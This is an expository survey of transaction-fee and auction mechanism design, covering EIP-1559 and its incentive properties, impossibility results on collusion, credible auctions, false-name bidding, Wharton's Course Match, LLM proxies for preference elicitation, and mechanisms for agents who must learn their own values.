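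Under EIP-1559, each block has a base fee, a minimum price per unit of gas that depends only on earlier blocks. The protocol burns this fee, so nobody receives it. Users set a cap on the total price per unit and can add a tip, which goes to the block's producer. With a cap of 60 gwei and a tip of 2, a user pays 52 when the base fee is 50. At a base fee of 59, the user pays 60 and the producer gets only 1. At 61, the transaction has to wait.

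Blocks have a target size and a limit of twice the target. After each block, the protocol updates the base fee by this formula:

new base fee = old base fee × (1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target))

*More Meters or More Prices?* (Wu and Leonardos, 2026) gives the current target as 30 million gas and the limit as 60 million. A full block therefore raises the base fee by 12.5%, a block of 45 million gas raises it by 6.25%, and an empty block lowers it by 12.5%. The increases compound over consecutive full blocks.

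| Full blocks in a row | Time | Base fee in gwei |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 12 seconds | 11.25 |
| 2 | 24 seconds | 12.66 |
| 3 | 36 seconds | 14.24 |
| 6 | 72 seconds | 20.27 |
| 20 | 4 minutes | 105 |

The formula can slightly lower the base fee even when average use is exactly on target. For example, a full block followed by an empty one takes the fee from 10 to 11.25 and then to 9.84.

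The protocol sets the next price from the size of the last block, not from bids, much as the electric utility reacts only to its last load reading. Blocks have spare room so that their size can indicate demand. If they were always full, their size would not show whether ten or ten thousand more transactions were waiting.

### Why a second-price auction fails

A second-price auction would also spare users the guesswork, but the producer could manipulate it. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which a block has room for three transactions and users bid 10, 8 and 3. Losing bids aren't recorded in the block, so everyone pays the lowest winning bid, 3, and the producer earns 9. If the producer replaces the bid of 3 with a fake transaction that bids 8, the two real users pay 8 each and the producer earns 16. The fake costs nothing because the producer pays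 its fee to itself, and nobody can distinguish it from a real transaction.

*Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) explains that the producer can also cheat without a fake bid, by colluding with a user. In Roughgarden's example, the user who bid 3 could bid 8 instead and privately get 6 back from the producer. All three users then pay 8, the producer keeps 18 after the refund, and the colluding user pays a net price of 2 for a place worth 3.

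Under EIP-1559, a fake transaction doesn't change what anyone else in the block pays, and the producer loses the base fee on it.

### Three requirements

Roughgarden judges fee rules by three requirements. Each user should have a simple bid that is best whatever the others do. A block producer who cares only about the current block should earn the most by following the rule and adding no fake transactions. No private deal between a producer and users should make everyone in it better off.

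EIP-1559 always meets the requirement for producers. It meets the requirement for users if nobody bids above their value and the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee plus a small tip that covers the producer's costs. The base fee then works like a price tag, and users can enter their true value as the cap. But if demand jumps and more users accept the base fee than the block can hold, they have to compete through tips, and bidding is a first-price auction again until the base fee catches up.

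Burning the base fee prevents side deals between users and the block producer. Suppose the producer kept a base fee of 10 and a user valued a place in the block at 6. The user could pay 10 and privately get 5 back, so the user would gain 1 and the producer would keep 5. The base fee would then no longer limit use. If the protocol burns the 10, the producer has no fee to refund.

Burning part of every bid in a first-price auction would give users a reason to bid almost nothing officially and pay the producer privately. EIP-1559 avoids this because current bids can't change the base fee it burns.

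| Rule | Simple for users | Producer follows it | No profitable side deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price auction | Almost | No | Almost |
| EIP-1559 | Except when demand jumps | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 with a fixed tip | Yes | Yes | Except when demand jumps |

With a fixed tip, users never have to bid against each other, but an urgent user can't officially outbid the others and so has a reason to pay the block producer privately.

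These results cover one block at a time. A producer who expects to make the next block too could leave the current one empty to lower the base fee from 10 to 8.75, and hope to collect some of the difference in tips. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) also shows that a producer who earns nothing from the base fee can demand a private payment from everyone who wants a place and refuse those who don't pay. Roughgarden's requirement doesn't rule this out, because it leaves the users worse off.

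This threat depends on one producer controlling the whole block. *Bayesian analysis of inclusion transaction fee mechanisms with multiple concurrent proposers* (Milionis and Babel, 2026) studies a system where several producers propose transactions at once and the same transaction may appear more than once. Charging users for every copy encourages them to send each transaction to only one producer. If the base fee is also high enough to leave ample space, the choice of transactions is efficient.

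### Why no fee rule meets every requirement

EIP-1559 and its fixed-tip version each fail one requirement when demand jumps. Chung and Shi proved that if blocks have limited space, no fee rule that ever accepts a transaction can be both strategy-proof for users and safe against collusion between the producer and a single user. The theorem also covers rules that use randomness or burn fees. The proof for rules without randomness is as follows.

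1. Under a strategy-proof rule, each user faces a threshold price that depends only on the other bids. The user gets in by bidding more than the threshold, and then pays exactly that amount.
2. A user can therefore change its bid without crossing the threshold and be no worse off. If this raised the producer's revenue, the two could collude and share the gain. The revenue must therefore stay the same.
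3. Revenue can't jump at the threshold either. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the producer would earn 1 more if a certain user got in. If the user's value is 4.99, it could bid 5 and lose 0.01, and the pair would gain 0.99. A similar deal works if revenue would rise when the user stays out.
4. No single bid can therefore affect revenue. Lower all the bids to zero, one after another, and revenue never changes. At the end nobody pays anything, so the producer must have earned nothing from the start.
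5. Now suppose the rule accepts a bid of 5 in some block. Add more users with a value of 6 than the block can hold. At least one of them stays out. The producer can ignore the other newcomers and put this user in the place of the one who bid 5. The user bids 5, gets in and gains at least 1, while the producer earns zero as before. The deal is profitable, so the rule isn't safe against collusion.

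The first four steps don't depend on the size of the block, so even with unlimited space, a rule with both properties can't pay producers any of the users' fees. EIP-1559 is consistent with this result when demand is normal, because it burns the base fee and tips only cover producers' costs. Ethereum pays producers a separate reward in new currency.

### Ways around the theorem

Chung and Shi treat fake bids as free if they don't win a place in the block, but on many blockchains users can't withdraw a bid, so a fake one may win a place in a later block and its bidder would then have to pay. Their burning second-price auction uses this risk. In its simplest form, a block holds some winning bids and some losing ones. Each winner pays the highest losing bid, the block's producer receives the sum of the losing bids in the block, and the protocol burns the rest of the payments.

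Suppose the bids are again 10, 8 and 3, and two of them win. The winners pay 3 each, the producer gets 3, and the protocol burns 3. If the producer replaces the lowest bid with a fake bid of 8, its revenue rises to 8, but in the worst case the fake bid later costs it 8, leaving it with nothing instead of 3.

If a fake transaction is likely to cost less than its full bid, or if the producer may collude with several users, the auction accepts only a random selection of the highest bids. For example, if fakes cost half their bid and the producer may collude with up to two users, the auction accepts only 20 of 80 candidates. As the expected cost of a fake approaches zero, so does the number of transactions the auction accepts.

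Tolerating small gains from cheating also allows some revenue, but Wu, Shi and Chung (2023), in *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, note that this revenue scales poorly. They obtain nearly optimal revenue when there are many users by assuming that enough of those users are honest, which the mechanism can't enforce.

In multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another. If a group of producers runs the fee auction this way, no producer can read the bids and then choose the most profitable fake bid. Shi, Chung and Wu showed that this makes some otherwise impossible fee rules possible. But producers must still earn nothing from fees if honesty is to be exactly optimal for users, producers and coalitions of the two. The technique also requires enough producers to follow the protocol.

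### The fee rule in practice

In *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the two weeks before the August 2021 change with the second half of that month. They recorded when transactions reached computers in North Carolina, Los Angeles, Montreal and Helsinki, and when they entered a block. Waiting times fell significantly, including for users who still bid the old way. Prices within a block became more uniform, but the general price level hardly changed at first.

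Users of the new format paid a median of 45 gwei, compared with 54 for the old one. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the users, since they chose their own format. Users might have had to compete through tips in the roughly 20% of blocks that were full, but tips mostly stayed below 10 gwei, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the old auction rarely returned. Burning the base fee also made profits from choosing and ordering transactions a much larger share of producers' income, which may encourage producers to pursue them.

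Block sizes swung widely after the change. Leonardos and colleagues found that the stability of such a system depends on the size of the price adjustment, much as it depends on the learning rate for autobidders. Small adjustments bring use towards the target, but large ones can cause chaos.

Average use has nevertheless followed the target closely. According to Wu and Leonardos, Ethereum raised its gas limit from 30 to 36 million in February 2025 and to 45 million in July. Their figures imply that use rose by about the same percentages as the limit, 20% and then 25%. The base fee fell by 88% and 59%, although changes in demand may explain part of the fall. From February to May 2026 the median base fee was about 0.11 gwei, compared with 30 to 200 gwei in August 2021. Blocks used an average of 30.4 million gas, slightly more than the target of 30 million. The lopsided formula would push use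 above the target.

A single base fee can't keep the use of several resources near their targets at once. Transactions use computing time, network capacity and permanent storage, and demand for storage responds most strongly to price. In a simplified example by Wu and Leonardos, storage reaches its target at a price of 1, but computing reaches its target only at 1/16. A shared price settles at 1 and leaves half of the computing target unused. In their simulations of larger blocks, separate prices allowed 4 to 34% more computing at similar levels of congestion. The simulations assume that demand for each resource depends only on its own price. This can't be tested on past data because Ethereum has never changed the relative prices.

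Ethereum already has a separate fee for blobs, large pieces of data that other blockchains store there temporarily. The Fusaka upgrade of December 2025 made it easier to adjust that fee's target and how quickly it responds (Ethereum Foundation, *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement*, 2025). The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will count permanent storage separately from other gas but keep one base fee, which will follow whichever count is higher. A further proposal, EIP-7999, would give computing, data and storage a separate base fee each.

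Glamsterdam has been running on one test network since October 2026. Developers postponed its launch on another after finding programs that relied on the old gas costs and would become vulnerable. They later decided to proceed without changing the upgrade, and the Ethereum Foundation (2026) has scheduled the second launch for 15 December. People have written software that depends on the details of the fee rule, so even an improvement to the rule can harm them.

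### Cheating that bidders can't detect

Ethereum's nodes recalculate the base fee and every payment, and reject any block where either is wrong, so the block's producer can only choose the transactions. An ordinary auctioneer, who speaks to each bidder privately, can also lie about the price. If a bidder offers $100 in a second-price auction and is billed $99, the bidder can't tell whether a rival really bid $99.

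In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that every bidder would find consistent with honest conduct. They cite a Connecticut auctioneer who charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

Their trilemma concerns single-item auctions that maximize the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. No such auction can be static, strategy-proof and credible at once.

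| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a strategy-proof auction, the winner's payment has to depend on the other bids. In a static auction, the auctioneer sees all the bids before setting the price, so the auctioneer can invent a rival bid just below the winner's. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the last rival drops out at $70. The auctioneer can sell for $70, or pretend someone has bid more and ask for $71. The remaining bidder accepts $71 with probability 29/30, so the bluff brings in $68.63 on average, less than the $70 from selling honestly.

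Despite the revelation principle, the static direct mechanism is thus a poor choice when the auctioneer isn't trustworthy.

The first-price auction is credible only if bidders know the reserve price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers a seller whose reserve depends on her privately known cost. In its example, each of two bidders values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with zero cost should announce a reserve of 1 to both, and a bidder with the higher value would then bid 5/3. If the first bidder bids 5/3, the seller can tell the second that the reserve is 2, which raises her expected revenue from 1.67 to ½ × 5/3 + ½ × 2 = 1.83. Bidders who anticipate this bid less, so the seller ends up worse off. The ascending auction remains credible, and so does the first-price auction if the seller announces her reserve publicly. Ethereum's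 base fee is a public reserve of this kind.

Cryptography can relax the trilemma. In Ferreira and Weinberg's deferred-revelation auction, each bidder submits a locked bid with a deposit, and all the bidders unlock their bids afterwards. The auctioneer can add locked fake bids and later open only the most useful one, but it loses the deposits on the others. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes an extension by Ganesh and Zhang to auctions with several winners, under certain assumptions about the bidders' values. The extension is credible when the possible sets of winners form a matroid, as when each bidder wants one of several identical slots, but not in general. The auction of two GPU slots, where A needs both, doesn't meet this condition.

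### Agents who compute the outcome themselves

Participants can also replace the centre by doing its calculations themselves. This is the subject of distributed algorithmic mechanism design, which Joan Feigenbaum, Christos Papadimitriou and Scott Shenker began to develop around 2000. One application was internet routing, where independent networks carry one another's traffic and each knows only its own cost. VCG pays each network on the cheapest route its own cost plus the difference in cost between that route and the best route without the network. Suppose the cheapest route costs 5, of which 2 is network X's cost, and the best route that avoids X costs 8. X receives 2 + (8 − 5) = 5. With Rahul Sami, the three researchers showed that networks can calculate these payments by adding a little information to the messages they already exchange to find routes.

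But X may now profit from a false calculation as well as a false report, for example by overstating the cost of the route that avoids it. Parkes and Shneidman proposed that all the agents help find the efficient outcome, but that no agent help calculate its own payment. In the two-slot auction, B and C would work out what they could have received without A. Running the software as intended is then an equilibrium, though the mechanism isn't strategy-proof. Ethereum has many nodes repeat the same calculation, which makes errors easy to detect but means that each node does all the work.

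### One owner with many names

An auction without a central operator may also have no way to identify its participants. In the two-slot auction, one owner posing as B and C could win both slots for nothing by bidding 12 under each name. Economists call this false-name bidding. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction of several different items can, all at once, always be efficient, leave no participant worse off for taking part, and make honest bidding under one name the best strategy.

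Selling both slots as a single item in a second-price auction would remove the trick, because extra bids from the same owner could only raise the price that owner pays. But suppose A valued the pair at 10, while B and C were different people who each wanted one slot, which B valued at 7 and C at 4. A would win both slots, and welfare would be 10 instead of the 11 from giving B and C one each.

Identity matters even more for software agents, because an owner can easily copy them and open accounts for the copies. In a lottery for computing time among ten laboratories, a laboratory that entered under eleven names would hold 11 of the 20 tickets. The system of debt accounts for sharing a server without money would have the same weakness if participants could register freely, since a laboratory that had reached its debt limit could return under a new name with a clean record.

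A posted price is much less vulnerable. When a block has enough room, splitting one transaction among a hundred accounts brings no discount, and the base fee depends only on total use. Berger, Felten and Fritsch (2026), in *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*, calculate the minimum total users must pay to exceed a planned level of use, even if they coordinate perfectly. With one target, the cheapest plan is usually to wait for the minimum price, stay exactly at the target for as long as possible, then use all the excess in a burst at the end.

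One example, based on a blockchain called Robinhood Chain, has a slow-moving price component that rises by a factor of about 2.7 for each day's worth of use above the target. Exceeding the target by 10% for 30 days adds up to three days' worth, so this component ends about 20 times higher. A second component reacts within seconds and makes a large final burst of use expensive. These prices limit total use, but they don't stop a rich owner with a thousand agents from buying most of it.

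The same identity problem arises when Ethereum chooses block producers. It selects them at random, in proportion to the ether they have deposited, so splitting a deposit among ten names doesn't improve an owner's chances. But this protection makes influence depend on wealth, which would defeat the purpose of a lottery meant to give each laboratory an equal share.

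## Assigning courses to students who cannot state their preferences exactly

The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania wants to give its students roughly equal access to popular courses and does not let them pay for seats. It knows who its students are, so nobody can take part under two names, and it runs the computers itself. But its students can't say exactly what they want. In *Course Match*, Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe the mechanism they built for the school, which has about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses each semester. The theory behind the mechanism assumes that each student can rank every possible combination of courses, but there are more than 42 billion ways to choose five courses out of 350, before excluding those with timetable conflicts.

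### Prices in artificial money

The simplest way to assign courses without money is to let students choose their whole schedules one after another, in random order. This is efficient and strategy-proof, but the last student gets whatever is left. Economists have proved that only mechanisms of this kind, called dictatorships, are both efficient and strategy-proof here, as Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*.

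Wharton used to run an auction in which students bid points for course seats. Points are worth nothing once the auction is over, so a student gains nothing by saving them, and the usual arguments for auctions with real money don't apply. Students also reported low satisfaction with the auction.

Course Match adapts a mechanism that the economist Eric Budish proposed in 2011, approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes:

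1. Students report their preferences.
2. Each student gets a budget of artificial money. The budgets are almost equal, but no two are the same.
3. A computer searches for course prices at which the number of students who want each course roughly equals the number of seats.
4. Each student receives the best schedule they can afford at those prices, according to their report.

Suppose Ana and Ben may each take two courses. Negotiation and Finance have one seat each, and Marketing has plenty. Both students value Negotiation at 90, Finance at 80 and Marketing at 30. If their budgets were identical, they would choose the same schedule at any prices, so no prices could fill each scarce seat with exactly one student. Suppose instead that Ana has a budget of 5,010 and Ben has 5,000. If Negotiation costs 5,005, Finance 3,000 and Marketing nothing, Ana takes Negotiation and Marketing, and Ben takes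 Finance and Marketing.

Ben envies Ana, but he would stop if she lost one course, Negotiation. Budish proved that any envy under the mechanism would likewise end if the envied student lost a single course. At Wharton, second-year students start with a budget of 5,000, and the random supplement is at most 80 if there are 800 of them. Unused money expires at the end of the semester, so students don't have to plan how much to save.

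The mechanism is strategy-proof only in the large. When there are many students, one report has little effect on prices, so truthful reporting is approximately optimal. A student could still gain by misreporting to influence a price if there are few students.

Prices that fill every course exactly may not exist. Budish's theorem guarantees only that some prices keep the total error small. Let *z*ⱼ be the number of students too many or too few in course *j*, not counting empty seats in a course with a price of zero. Then there are prices for which

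√(Σ *z*ⱼ²) ≤ √(*kM*/2)

where *M* is the number of courses and *k* is the most that one student can take. With 300 courses and *k* = 8, every course could be wrong by two seats. Wharton can't put 42 students in a room with 40 chairs, so Course Match next raises prices until no course exceeds its maximum, and then tries to fill seats that this leaves empty.

The search is slow because the computer has to find every student's best affordable schedule for each set of prices it tries. Budish and colleagues estimate that a full run finds 4.25 billion such schedules, which would take seven weeks at a thousandth of a second each. Wharton therefore divided the work among many servers and allowed about two days for the run.

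*Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) presents a much faster algorithm that produced no clearing error on real course allocation problems. A variant was already in use by then, and Soumalias and colleagues report that an ordinary laptop can find the prices for a large business school in under ten minutes. In the 2023 paper's experiments with real students' preferences, some simple and plausible misreports benefited the students who made them, even though the mechanism was strategy-proof in the large. Strengthening one of the fairness conditions made such opportunities much rarer in the experiments.

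### What students leave out of their reports

Students can't rank billions of schedules, so Wharton asks them to give each course a value from 0 to 100 and lets them add an adjustment between −200 and 200 for any pair of courses. A student who values Entrepreneurship at 80 and Venture Capital at 70 but wants only one of them can give the pair an adjustment of −150, so that taking both is worth nothing. The website then lists the student's ten or so best schedules according to these numbers, and a student who disagrees with the order can change the numbers.

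The form doesn't allow adjustments for combinations of three or more courses because Budish and colleagues judged that the extra precision was not worth the complexity. Every value also starts at zero, so Course Match treats any course a student doesn't rate as unwanted.

Before Wharton adopted the system, Budish and Judd Kessler tested it in a laboratory with students choosing among 25 courses. Soumalias and colleagues summarize the results:

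- On average, students entered a value for only half of the courses.
- They used an average of 1.08 of the 300 possible pair adjustments, and the median student used none.
- The values they did enter were often inaccurate.
- About 16% of students would have preferred another schedule to the one they received, and the median difference in value was 13%.

Students were still happier with Course Match than with the points auction and thought it fairer. Budish and Kessler concluded that the reports were accurate enough to deliver these benefits. Surveys before and after the change at Wharton also found large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness. But the experiment showed that students with no reason to lie can still report their preferences inaccurately, a problem that strategy-proofness doesn't address.

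### Comparison questions and LLM proxies

Soumalias and colleagues designed a version of Course Match that looks for mistakes in students' reported preferences by asking questions such as "Do you prefer schedule A or schedule B?" Students first fill in the usual form. The system then trains a neural network for each student to predict how much that student values any schedule. After each answer, it retrains the network in less than a second and chooses the next question. Students can stop whenever they like. The final allocation uses the networks' predictions, or the form alone for students who answer no questions.

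The system builds a ranked list from the student's answers. Suppose a student prefers schedule A to B and B to C, and the system wants to place schedule D. It first asks the student to compare D with B. If the student prefers D, it asks for a comparison of D with A. These two answers determine how D compares with all three of the others, so the number of known comparisons grows faster than the number of questions. The network then applies what it has learned to similar schedules. According to Soumalias and colleagues, methods that ignore similarity would need more than 100,000 questions per student.

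In simulations, asking students ten questions raised the average value of their schedules by 7 to 11%, and the value for the worst-off student by 17 to 29%. Even one question helped. The simulated students made mistakes at rates that matched the laboratory experiment, but the simulations did not account for students getting bored or misreading a question about two long lists of courses.

An LLM could answer some of these questions on the student's behalf. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) studies this approach for course allocation. It cites a 2024 finding that LLM proxies matched people's interview answers with 85% accuracy. Choosing between schedules is a different task, but if a proxy were also right 85% of the time there, with independent errors, it would answer all ten questions correctly only about one time in five.

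Errors by different students' proxies may also be correlated. If many students use the same model and it underrates courses with dull titles, demand for those courses, and therefore their prices, will fall across the whole school. Students who make their own errors are less likely to all make the same one.

### Agents who must work out what they want

A student could avoid many mistakes by reading every syllabus and talking to former students, but this takes time. *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2005) studies agents with this problem. A deliberative agent has to compute or gather information to learn its own preferences, and it plans how to use its limited resources for doing so. It can also investigate other agents' preferences, which Larson and Sandholm call strategic deliberation.

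To see why an agent might do this, suppose A and B compete for a GPU slot in a second-price auction. The slot is worth either 100 or 20 to A, with equal probability, and A can easily find out which. It is worth either 80 or 0 to B, also with equal probability. B can learn its own value at a cost of 4 and A's at a cost of 1.

| What B does | Expected gain in the auction | Expected cost of investigating | Net gain |
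|---|---|---|---|
| Bids its average value, 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Learns its own value, then bids it | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Learns A's value, then its own only if A's is 20 | 15 | 3 | 12 |

If A's value is 100, B can't profitably win, so anything it spends on learning its own value is wasted. B therefore does best by investigating A's value first. The second-price auction makes rivals' values irrelevant to how much B should bid, but not to what B should investigate.

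The revelation principle offers little help. Larson and Sandholm show that a version of it holds if an agent's type includes its methods of investigation, their costs and likely results, and the details of the problem it has to solve. Each agent would report all this to the centre, which would do the thinking for everyone. To assign courses this way, Wharton would have to work out from each student's circumstances how much they would enjoy every course.

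Larson and Sandholm instead propose three properties that a good mechanism should have:

- The centre leaves it to the agents to work out their own preferences.
- No agent has a reason to investigate another agent's preferences.
- No agent has a reason to act in a way that would convince others that its true preferences are impossible.

They prove that no mechanism has all three properties for every possible set of deliberative agents, except trivial mechanisms in which some agent can't affect the outcome, such as a dictatorship or a pure lottery. The example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose the auction lets A announce its value before B investigates. If B believes the announcement, it no longer needs to spy on A. But when A's value is 20, announcing it honestly gives A an expected gain of only 10, because B will investigate and win half the time. If A announces 100 instead, B stays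 away and A gets the slot for nothing, a gain of 20. So A misleads B, and if B expects this and ignores the announcement, it goes back to spying.

The theorem implies that every mechanism fails for some agents, not necessarily all. Larson and Sandholm's earlier experiments suggest that agents are most likely to investigate one another when some can do so with much less effort than others. A designer can also give up the first property and let the centre guide the agents' investigations, as in Cavallo and Parkes's auction, where the centre tells agents when to investigate their own values.

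### Asking only what the outcome depends on

A mechanism can also reduce how much agents need to find out. *Auction design with costly preference elicitation* (Parkes, 2005) gives an example with three bidders whose true values for one item are 4, 8 and 12. Only the second bidder knows its value exactly.

| Bidder | What it knows | In a sealed second-price auction | In a rising-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
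| 1 | Its value is between 2 and 7 | Has to work out that its value is 4 | Leaves when the price has passed 7 |
| 2 | Its value is 8 | Bids 8 | Leaves when the price passes 8 |
| 3 | Its value is between 11 and 15 | Has to work out that its value is 12 | Wins and pays about 8 |

In the rising-price auction, bidders 2 and 3 can outbid each other up to 8 without learning anything. By then the price has passed bidder 1's upper bound, so bidder 1 can leave without knowing whether the item is worth 2 or 7. Bidder 3 doesn't need its exact value either, because even its lower bound is above the final price. Both auctions sell the item to the right bidder at essentially the same price.

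This depends on the order of events. In Parkes's auction, a losing bidder has to choose between bidding and leaving only when nobody else wants to bid. If bidder 1 had faced that choice at a price of 3, it would have had to investigate.

The ordinary revelation principle treats the two auctions as equivalent because it doesn't account for the effort of answering. Parkes proves an incremental revelation principle that does. Any outcome that a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by one in which agents answer a series of questions about their types, have reason to answer honestly, and reveal no more than they did in the original mechanism. The proof gives each agent a proxy inside the mechanism, which plays the agent's equilibrium strategy and questions the agent only when the next move depends on the answer. Bidder 1, for example, might only have to say whether the item is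 worth more than 8, rather than exactly what it is worth.

The proxy needs a way to determine whether a question is worth the effort of answering it. Parkes therefore assumes that agents can describe, without effort, how hard different questions are to answer and what the answers are likely to be. He considers this more reasonable than assuming that they can state all their values without effort. A London bus operator, for example, may be able to explain how it would estimate the cost of a route without having made estimates for thousands of combinations of routes.

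Parkes then compared auctions by simulation. In one test, each of 30 bidders at first knew only that their value was between 0 and 10. Each question cost a bidder 0.05 and narrowed the range of possible values by 70%. He measured efficiency as the winner's value divided by the highest value among the bidders.

| Auction | Efficiency | Questions per bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Rising price | 96.1% | 1 on average |
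| Sealed bids | 92.1% | 1 each |
| Fixed price | 91.6% | 0.29 on average |

The first two auctions used the same number of questions, but with the rising price, more of them went to bidders with high values, whose answers mattered most. More than half the bidders answered no questions. When 20 bidders competed for ten items and each wanted only one, rising prices led to an efficient allocation with about half the questions needed to learn every value exactly.

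These bidders followed rules of thumb, because Parkes could not compute the equilibrium of an auction in which bidders also decide what to investigate. In the rising-price auction, for instance, they treated the current price as final. The saving also disappears in the worst case, when two bidders have almost the same value, because any auction that always picks the right winner then requires them to determine their values very precisely. Apart from any such saving, later experiments suggest that bidders find rising-price auctions easier to play correctly.

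### Products and policies that people don't yet know

Parkes's bidders investigate when doing so helps them bid. A designer who wants to know what people would think of an unfamiliar option may need them to investigate it even when they have little to gain. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) consider a company that wants to forecast demand for a new AI model before its launch.

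The standard method for measuring willingness to pay is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Each participant states the most they would pay for a product, the experimenter draws a random price, and the participant buys at that price if it is lower than the amount they stated. People who know their value do best to state it truthfully because, as in a second-price auction, the amount they state affects whether they buy but not the price they pay.

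Suppose the product is worth either 100 or nothing to each person. If it is good, 70% of people will value it at 100, and if it is poor, only 30% will. The product is equally likely to be good or poor, and the random price lies between 0 and 100. A participant who learns nothing reports 50 and expects to gain 12.50. A participant who learns their value first expects to gain 25, minus the cost of learning it. Anyone for whom learning costs more than 12.50 will therefore report 50, and if everyone does this, the company learns nothing, however many people it asks.

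Camara and colleagues add a first stage in which participants earn a large bonus for accurately predicting the group's average answer in the second stage. If the others know their values, the average will be 70 or 30. A participant's own value is a clue to which, so learning it improves the prediction. As long as people's errors are related, each person can predict the average better by learning more. Once the errors are unrelated, they cancel out in a large group, and the average answer equals the average value.

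There is also a bad equilibrium in which everyone reports 50, because a participant who expects the others to do so can predict 50 and collect the full bonus without learning anything. Camara and colleagues prove that in a large sample, the best equilibrium estimates the average value as well as if everyone knew their own value. Even the worst equilibrium gives an estimate at least as good as one based only on the participants' initial beliefs. The standard mechanism can do worse than an estimate based only on those beliefs, even in its best equilibrium.

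The guarantee covers the average value but not other quantities that a company may care about more. In the bad equilibrium, everyone reports 50, so it looks as if nobody would buy the product at 60, even though someone who knew only the initial beliefs would correctly expect half of the people to buy it. Camara and colleagues prove that no mechanism can give the same guarantee for measures that differ meaningfully from an average, such as the number of buyers at a given price or the price that brings in the most revenue. This holds even if the designer can recruit any number of people and spend any amount of money.

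The same idea works for votes. Members of a citizens' assembly first bet on the margin of a vote, then vote, and the majority wins. The rewards depend only on the accuracy of the bets, so nobody is rewarded for voting a particular way. The designer deliberately rewards members for investigating each other, whereas Larson and Sandholm wanted to remove every reason to do so. The method is less useful to Wharton, which needs to know what each student wants and not just the average.

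### Learning a value only through use

Even a diligent student may not know whether a course is good until the first class. Wharton therefore lets students drop and add courses around the start of the semester, on a first-come, first-served basis. A mechanism that repeatedly allocates the same kinds of goods can use what students learn this way to improve later allocations.

A centre that can learn an option's value only by trying it faces a bandit problem. Each trial may use up a chance to choose something better. Regret is the total welfare lost compared with always choosing the best allocation. Kandasamy and colleagues (2023) studied VCG with agents who report a number after receiving each allocation, and showed that honesty becomes the best strategy in the long run. Their method has to try every option, so it works only when the number of options is finite.

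*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by asking for comparisons instead of numbers. In its main example, a grid operator needs households to reduce their electricity use. A household may find it hard to put a price on doing the laundry later, but can say whether it would prefer that to turning down the heating. The centre chooses informative comparisons, estimates each household's costs from the answers, and uses the estimates to calculate the VCG allocation and payments.

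VCG's guarantees hold only up to the estimation error. After *K* questions per household, the most a household can gain by lying and the most an honest household can lose both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving them takes four times as many questions.

Over *T* rounds, the regret grows roughly as *T*^(2/3). A simple calculation shows where this rate comes from. If the centre spends *n* rounds on learning, it loses an amount proportional to *n*. In each later round, it loses an amount proportional to 1/√*n* because its estimates are imperfect. The total is therefore about

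*n* + *T*/√*n*

and the two parts balance when *n* is about *T*^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this means 100 rounds of learning out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million. The loss per round falls towards zero, but slowly.

These results assume that a household's preferences stay the same and that its costs depend linearly on features the centre knows, such as the amount and timing of the electricity. The centre also needs to know how consistently people answer.

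### Options that some agents have never thought of

An agent that doesn't know an option's value can ask about it only if it is aware of the option. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) introduces a theory of mechanisms for agents who are unaware of some possibilities, using the first stealth aircraft as an example. In 1975, Denys Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, came across a Soviet mathematician's method for calculating how strongly a surface reflects radar, which led to the aircraft. Lockheed's rival Northrop and the US military could not have asked what such a design would cost if the idea had never occurred to them.

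A static mechanism can't be relied on here, because agents report before they have heard one another's ideas. Pram and Schipper's mechanism instead works in rounds. Agents describe their values or costs in as much detail as they can, a mediator tells everyone about all the possibilities these reports raise, and the agents can then expand their reports. When nobody has anything to add, the mediator chooses the efficient outcome, with payments based on VCG. The designer doesn't have to know the possible outcomes in advance, but must commit to choosing the efficient one among those that come up.

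Agents also need a reason to share their ideas. Suppose two firms, X and Y, compete to build an aircraft in an auction where the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. With the usual design, X's cost is 100 and Y's is 130, so X wins and earns 30. X knows of a new design that would cost X 90 to build and Y 70. If X reveals the design, total cost falls by 30, but Y wins and X earns nothing. X will therefore keep quiet unless it receives at least 30 for the idea.

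Pram and Schipper add a payment for an agent that alone brings the others to the final level of awareness. The payment compensates the agent for what it loses by raising everyone's awareness. In their procurement auction, the buyer pays this even if another firm wins the contract. With these payments, honesty is an agent's best strategy at each stage, as far as the agent can foresee. This result relies on the fact that agents can hide an idea but can't report one they don't have.

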